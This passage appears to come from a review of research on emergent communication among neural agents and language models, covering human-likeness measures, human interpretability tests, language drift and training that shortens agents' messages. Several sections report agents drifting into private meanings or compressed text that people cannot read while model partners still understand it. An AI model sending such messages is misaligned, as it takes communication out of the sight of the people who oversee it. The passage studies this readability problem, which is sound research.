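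The resemblance to human grammar may come from the sizes of the attributes. Endings for a two-valued and a three-valued attribute require five forms if they are separate and six if they are merged, while merging the two-valued attribute with the root would raise the number of forms from 44 to 84. The resemblance would not necessarily help a reader, since networks took about six times as long to learn the artificial language with merged attributes as the fully regular ones.

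Gilberti and colleagues also imitated the limits of pronunciation by penalising two even-numbered or two odd-numbered symbols in a row. The agents then relied more on continuous blocks to build their messages. This could make the words easier for an analyst to find, though the researchers acknowledge that the alternating pattern may just have made the messages more compressible. Topographic similarity rose clearly in two of the three versions with verb roots, but not in the main one.

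### Where measures of human-likeness fail

A low topographic similarity does not prove that a code is unreadable. Bailey and colleagues compare "My dog is large" with "He is big, my hound", which mean nearly the same thing but have few letters in common. Adding "not" to a sentence changes its meaning a great deal but its form very little, and between 9% and 32% of English sentences contain a negation. English speakers read both paraphrases and negations without difficulty.

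Galke and Raviv conclude from this weakness that the supposed difference between people and networks was probably a fault of measurement. They cite a reanalysis by Conklin and Smith, who found that compositional structure does emerge reliably and helps networks generalise once the measure allows for several forms with the same meaning. (Galke and Raviv call these homonyms, but the usual term is synonyms.) Bailey and colleagues are more cautious, because they also found studies in which compositional codes failed to generalise. Agents may settle on a regular system of concepts that fits the training data but is not the one the researchers had in mind.

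Alternative measures also have problems. In a comparison by Korbak and colleagues, only tree reconstruction error correctly classified every artificial language. It tests how well a message can be rebuilt by combining the forms for its concepts step by step. This requires knowing both the concepts and the order in which they combine, for example that a ball is on a table and not the reverse, and nobody has that information for ordinary photographs.

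When the meanings are photographs, researchers often take the distances between them from an image-recognition network. Bailey and colleagues suggest using the agents' own representations instead, partly because Bouchacourt and Baroni found that these drift away from the input. This may detect structure better, but it predicts readability less well. The speaker represented a cabin and a telephone almost identically. A code that gave them similar messages would score higher on topographic similarity, but the resemblance would confuse a person. Researchers who want to predict whether people can read a code should take the distances from human judgements of similarity.

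Galke and Raviv judge human-likeness by three tendencies: common meanings have shorter forms, compositional structure emerges and helps learners, and larger communities develop more systematic languages. According to them, networks match people on each tendency once researchers add a suitable pressure, such as a length penalty or differences in learning speed between agents. This match is useful for studying how languages evolve, but none of the three tendencies requires a person to understand the resulting language.

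### People as listeners

Tests with human readers are much rarer than statistical comparisons. Lazaridou and colleagues linked their agents' symbols to English words, then tested whether people could partly interpret how the agents used them. In one case, people had to work out that the symbol for "dolphin" referred to a photograph of water. They were interpreting an English word in an unusual context, so they did not have to learn an unfamiliar code.

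In *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces*, Tucker, Li and colleagues (2021) asked people to interpret a symbol that had no label. Their agents learned to distinguish pictures of six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle. Each of the ten symbols was a point on a plane, and the agents learned the positions during training. Participants saw eight of the points with English labels and a ninth without one. They then chose whether the unlabelled point referred to a picture of an animal or a picture of a vehicle.

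People chose correctly 70% of the time, with a standard error of 5 percentage points, across five trained models and about 300 responses per model. Guessing would give 50%, and people could do no better with ordinary symbols, which are all equally far apart. When the points came from an English language model's representations of the class names, people scored 66%, a difference that could be due to chance.

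This is direct evidence that people can interpret an emergent symbol they have not studied, but the task was easy. Participants could succeed by noticing whether the point was closer to the animals or the vehicles. Training had also encouraged this grouping, because the agents earned a reward of 0.75 for confusing two animals or two vehicles and none for confusing an animal with a vehicle. If errors were equally common in both directions, 70% accuracy corresponds to about 0.12 bits per symbol, whereas identifying one of ten classes takes 3.3 bits.

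Tucker and colleagues also reversed the roles, so that people described pictures in English and agents had to pick the right one. The agents had learned, with the help of 100 labelled examples, to use a language model's representations of English words as their symbols. They chose correctly 70% of the time for classes seen in training but 56% for classes left out of it. The people had nothing to learn, because the designers had made the agents' symbols compatible with English.

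The design of *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) would suit a stricter test. In it, 45 people learned 15 made-up words, such as "watopo", that had been randomly paired with meanings. They used the words with another person or a language model, then labelled 27 meanings, 12 of which were new to them. If the words came from neural agents instead, the 12 new meanings would help distinguish people who had learned a rule from those who had memorised a list. Comparing codes with high and low XferBench scores in this way would directly test whether language-like statistics make a code easier to read.

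Using a code during a joint task is harder still. *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams* (2022) had people learn what agents' symbols meant while working with the agents. Citing earlier research, it reports that agents trained with ordinary discrete symbols often do worse with people than with other agents. A single symbol may combine what an agent intends to do with where it is, which is convenient for a partner trained with it but hard for a newcomer to interpret.

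## Language-model agents trained to send fewer tokens

Language models, unlike the agents in most of the earlier experiments, already write text that people can read. Developers have reason to shorten the messages these models exchange, because every token takes computing time. The evidence suggests that penalizing length does not by itself make the messages unreadable. It seems to matter more whether the listener changes along with the speaker, and whether anything keeps the messages close to ordinary language.

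### Language drift

Researchers first saw pretrained agents lose ordinary language in experiments that did not penalise length. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) linked two networks that had learned from human translations, one translating French to English and the other English to German. They then trained the networks together on photo captions and rewarded the first only for helping the second produce the right German, so nothing required the text passed between them to remain English.

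The BLEU score for the German rose from 16.3 to 24.5, while the score for the English fell from 27.2 to 12.4. The English version of a sentence about an old man looking at a table ended with the word "table" repeated many times. One trained pair of networks used "punk" for "child" in 15 of 35 captions, and the second network still translated it as *Kind*. Lee and colleagues call this language drift.

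Most of the improvement did not depend on drift. The German score still reached 22.4 when the researchers froze the first network and trained only the second. Rewarding the first network for plausible English raised the English score from 12.4 to 21.6, and a further reward for matching the photograph raised it to 23.7. The German score also rose, to 27.9. The researchers also had to cap message length, because the first network tended to repeat tokens instead of ending its sentence.

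*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of drift. In structural drift, messages become ungrammatical. In semantic drift, words stop fitting what they describe. In pragmatic drift, people interpret a message differently from the listener that trained with the speaker. Lazaridou and her colleagues tested speakers in a game with two similar cartoon scenes, where guessing is correct 50% of the time.

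| Speaker | Success with its trained listener | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Invented code | 98% | 50% |
| Caption writer with no training on the game | 77% | 78% |
| Caption writer trained on the game | 82% | 62% |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from its original language | 79% | 69% |
| Frozen caption writer that learns which of its captions to send | 83% | 86% |

Freezing the caption writer protected its grammar, but agents can still give grammatical English a private meaning. In a further test, the speaker could send only captions that people had written. When training changed only the speaker's choice of caption, people chose the correct picture 92% of the time and the trained listener 88%. When training also changed how both agents processed the pictures, the listener's success rate rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%. In one round the speaker sent "Mike has a hat",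 which was true of both pictures, and the listener still chose correctly.

### A reward for success, brevity and naturalness

Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *OPTIMA*, added a charge for length. Their method, Optima, trains two cooperating agents, both played by the same copy of Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. In some tasks, each agent has part of the information needed to answer a question. In others, one agent solves a problem and the other criticises the solution. The method generates several conversations for each question, scores them, trains the model to favour the better ones, and repeats the process. The score is

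R = R_task − λ_token · R_token + λ_loss · (1/R_loss)

- R_task measures success. Depending on the task, it is either accuracy or F1, a measure of the overlap between the agents' answer and the correct one.
- R_token is the number of tokens in the conversation divided by the number in the longest conversation sampled for the same question, so it cannot exceed 1.
- R_loss measures how unlikely the text is under the original Llama model. It is the model's loss on the least likely turn, so one strange message lowers the score of the whole conversation.
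- The weights are between 0.4 and 0.6 for λ_token and between 0.6 and 1 for λ_loss.

If two conversations both reach the right answer, and the weights are 0.6 on the token term and 1 on the R_loss term, a 200-token conversation with an R_loss of 2 scores 1 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.9. A 50-token conversation with an R_loss of 3 scores 1 − 0.15 + 0.33 = 1.18, which is higher despite its less natural text. The token term subtracts at most 0.6, less than the 1 point for a right answer. The fixed penalty on agents trained from scratch had no such limit and could outweigh everything else early in training.

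These are the results for the version of Optima that alternates between imitating the best conversations and learning from pairs of better and worse ones. Each cell gives the score, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

| Task | Untrained agents, ordinary language | Untrained agents, concise formats | Optima |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (questions that need several documents) | 25.9 (544) | 24.7 (118) | 74.2 (55) |
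| HotpotQA (similar questions) | 28.4 (571) | 28.2 (98) | 55.6 (63) |
| ARC-C (school science) | 71.4 (478) | 60.2 (221) | 77.1 (88) |
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 72.5 (515) | 71.0 (411) | 80.4 (247) |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 29.8 (1,518) | 26.1 (644) | 29.3 (488) |

On 2WikiMultiHopQA, agents trained with Optima scored nearly three times as high as untrained agents while using a tenth of the tokens. The comparison does not show that brevity improved the answers, because the untrained agents had no practice on these tasks. Much of the saving did not require training, since instructing the agents to use concise formats cut their conversations from 544 tokens to 118.

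### Removing one term at a time

Chen and colleagues also trained agents without the token term or without the naturalness term, on two tasks and with three training methods.

| Task and training method | Full reward | No token term | No naturalness term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, imitation | 72.4 (61) | 72.4 (290) | 69.7 (45) |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, pairs | 66.1 (36) | 72.9 (183) | 63.0 (55) |
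| 2WikiMultiHopQA, both | 74.2 (55) | 63.5 (220) | 66.7 (38) |
| ARC-C, imitation | 74.1 (92) | 74.2 (580) | 72.6 (70) |
| ARC-C, pairs | 74.5 (98) | 75.5 (266) | 74.4 (81) |
| ARC-C, both | 77.1 (88) | 76.9 (355) | 76.3 (63) |

Without the token term, conversations were about three to six times as long. The effect on scores was small for ARC-C and inconsistent for 2WikiMultiHopQA, so shorter conversations did not consistently lower scores. Without the naturalness term, all six scores fell, some only slightly, and messages became shorter in five of the six cases.

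In one sample task, two agents had to say which of two films came out later. Without the naturalness term, one agent sent only "1968" and a final answer, and the other sent "2011" and the same answer. With the term, each agent first sent a film's title and release year as labelled fields, and they gave the answer afterwards. Both pairs answered correctly, but only the messages sent with the term showed an outsider which film each year referred to.

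The second question was which of earthquakes, landslides, volcanoes and wind changes the Earth's surface most slowly. Without the term, one agent wrote "Volcano: longest-lasting" and the other accepted the wrong answer. With it, the first agent set out its reasoning in three short sentences, and the second corrected the answer to wind. Chen and colleagues argue that very short reasoning makes errors harder for a partner to find. A person would presumably have the same difficulty.

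Before training, the agents' exchanges were repetitive and unfocused. By the last rounds, they were brief and often left out steps that a partner could infer. Both the reward and the prompts contributed to this change, since most of the prompts told the agents that natural language was "suitable for human, but not for you" and that using too many tokens would make them fail. Chen and colleagues use the naturalness term as a proxy for readability, but they did not test readability with human readers.

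The term may also be too weak to keep messages readable. In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked models to compress texts without requiring that people be able to read the results. The compressed texts mixed abbreviations, symbols, emojis and several languages. University students answered fewer questions correctly from these versions than from the originals, while the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro remained accurate. The human test used only ten texts.

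For Llama 3 8B, compression raised the perplexity of the texts from 9.6 to 177, and so the loss from 2.3 to 5.2. In Optima's formula, with λ_loss at 1, this would reduce the naturalness bonus from 0.44 to 0.19. With λ_token at 0.6, a conversation about 41% shorter than the longest one would make up the difference. When Zhu and colleagues had agents communicate in such compressed text, the agents used 39% to 44% fewer tokens and kept at least 96.6% of the original score. The comparison is rough because Optima uses the loss on the worst turn, but it suggests that the reward would barely discourage text that people struggle to read.

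### A charge per word, tested on people

Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, measured both how short the messages were and how well people understood them. In their game, a speaker repeatedly describes the same four pictures, in random order, to a listener who has to pick the right one. People usually shorten their descriptions as they play, but language models tend not to.

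At each turn, a speaker based on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, produced four descriptions. The researchers trained it to prefer the shortest one that the listener model understood over any that failed or used more words. For comparison, they trained other speakers only to succeed or only to be brief.

With human listeners, the speaker trained for both goals shortened its messages by 41% over a game with photographs, while the listeners' accuracy rose by about 15%. With tangrams (abstract figures made of simple shapes), messages became 29% shorter and accuracy rose by 27%. The speaker trained only for success was more accurate, but its messages were much longer and grew by 7% over the game. By the last repetition, people responded faster to the speaker trained for both goals, but in the photograph games they did not clearly say it was easier to understand.

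Training the speaker only to be brief reduced accuracy almost to chance in tests where the listener was a model, not a person. Pixtral, a second model trained for both goals, shortened its messages by only 13%, so the size of the effect depends on the model.

The successful speaker mainly dropped function words, such as articles and prepositions, as people do in this game. It also dropped unhelpful details, such as kites that appeared in two of the pictures. These messages stayed readable partly because the listener had seen the earlier, longer descriptions. A person who joined at the end might not understand them, but the experiment did not test this.

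The training method probably also helped. The listener model had learned from human captions and did not change while the speaker trained, so the two could not develop private meanings together. Lazaridou and colleagues found some support for this when they retrained four speakers with a fixed listener. People understood three of them better than before, though one of the three only slightly. In Optima, by contrast, both agents change together.

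*Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) instead trained language models on data from human conversations. This also made them better at forming short shared descriptions, even though they had not practised the game.

### When people and models share a language

A human partner can keep words short even without a penalty for length. In *Shaping Shared Languages*, 15 pairs of people, 15 pairs of language models and 15 mixed pairs communicated with made-up words such as "watopo" and adapted them as they did so. The model was Llama 3 70B, which learned from examples in its prompt rather than through further training.

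Pairs of people improved from 52% to 80% accuracy over four rounds, where guessing would give 25%. Mixed pairs reached 66%, the lowest of the three groups, although their accuracy was still rising. Nine of the 15 people in mixed pairs believed their partner was human.

Pairs of models produced longer words than pairs of people did and more often used one word for several meanings. On average, 62% of the models' words were unique, compared with 84% for people. When a model was paired with a person, both word length and the share of unique words were closer to those of human pairs. The researchers attribute this to the model adapting to human preferences for simplicity and efficiency.

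Topographic similarity was nevertheless lower in the mixed pairs than in the model pairs, so a higher score did not mean a more human-like language. In all three groups, though, pairs with more structured languages communicated better.

### Fixed message budgets

Other experiments limit language models' messages without training the models. In *TeamGym* (2026), teams of agents with different information succeeded 55% of the time with 32 tokens per message and 79% with 128, but did no better with 256. Agents can also save tokens by sending fewer messages. In *Cost-Effective Communication* (2025), agents bid for the right to speak and learned to stay silent more often when the total budget was small. Neither result shows whether people could read the messages.

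A limit has to be very tight before models abandon ordinary words. Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, had models describe one of ten pictures under different word limits. These are the results for GPT-4o:

| Pictures | Accuracy, 1 word | Accuracy, 5 words | Accuracy, 100 words | Invented words, 1-word limit |
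|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 78% | 94% | 97% | 46% |
| Everyday photographs | 91% | 92% | 100% | 14% |
| Simple geometric objects | 50% | 88% | 95% | 64% |

When it had two words to use, the model almost stopped inventing new ones. Some of its inventions, such as "Surfdog", are easy to interpret, while others, such as "blorple", are not.

Explicit instructions had a stronger effect. When the researchers told the agents to invent an efficient language, accuracy on flags rose from 79% to 89% with descriptions of about ten characters, and invented words appeared at every length limit. A receiver that was not told about the new language scored 10 to 15 percentage points lower on flags and 30 to 40 points lower on geometric objects. That receiver was another model, so the result is only indirect evidence about human readers.

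Agents can sometimes meet a tight budget with plain messages if they can ask questions. In one task from *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026), one agent has a table of yes-or-no entries and the other needs a single entry. With a budget of 64 tokens, the agents got the right answer in 74 of 100 cases when the first agent sent labelled entries without knowing which one mattered, and in all 100 when the second agent asked for the entry first.

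Packing the table into hexadecimal code, where each character stands for four entries, also worked perfectly for tables of up to 64 entries. With 1,024 entries, the packed table fitted into 256 tokens, but the receiving model answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly until the researchers allowed it more reasoning. When the agents asked first, they solved all 25 cases within 64 tokens. This method depends on the agents asking, and a smaller model from another family left out the question in 32 of 50 cases.
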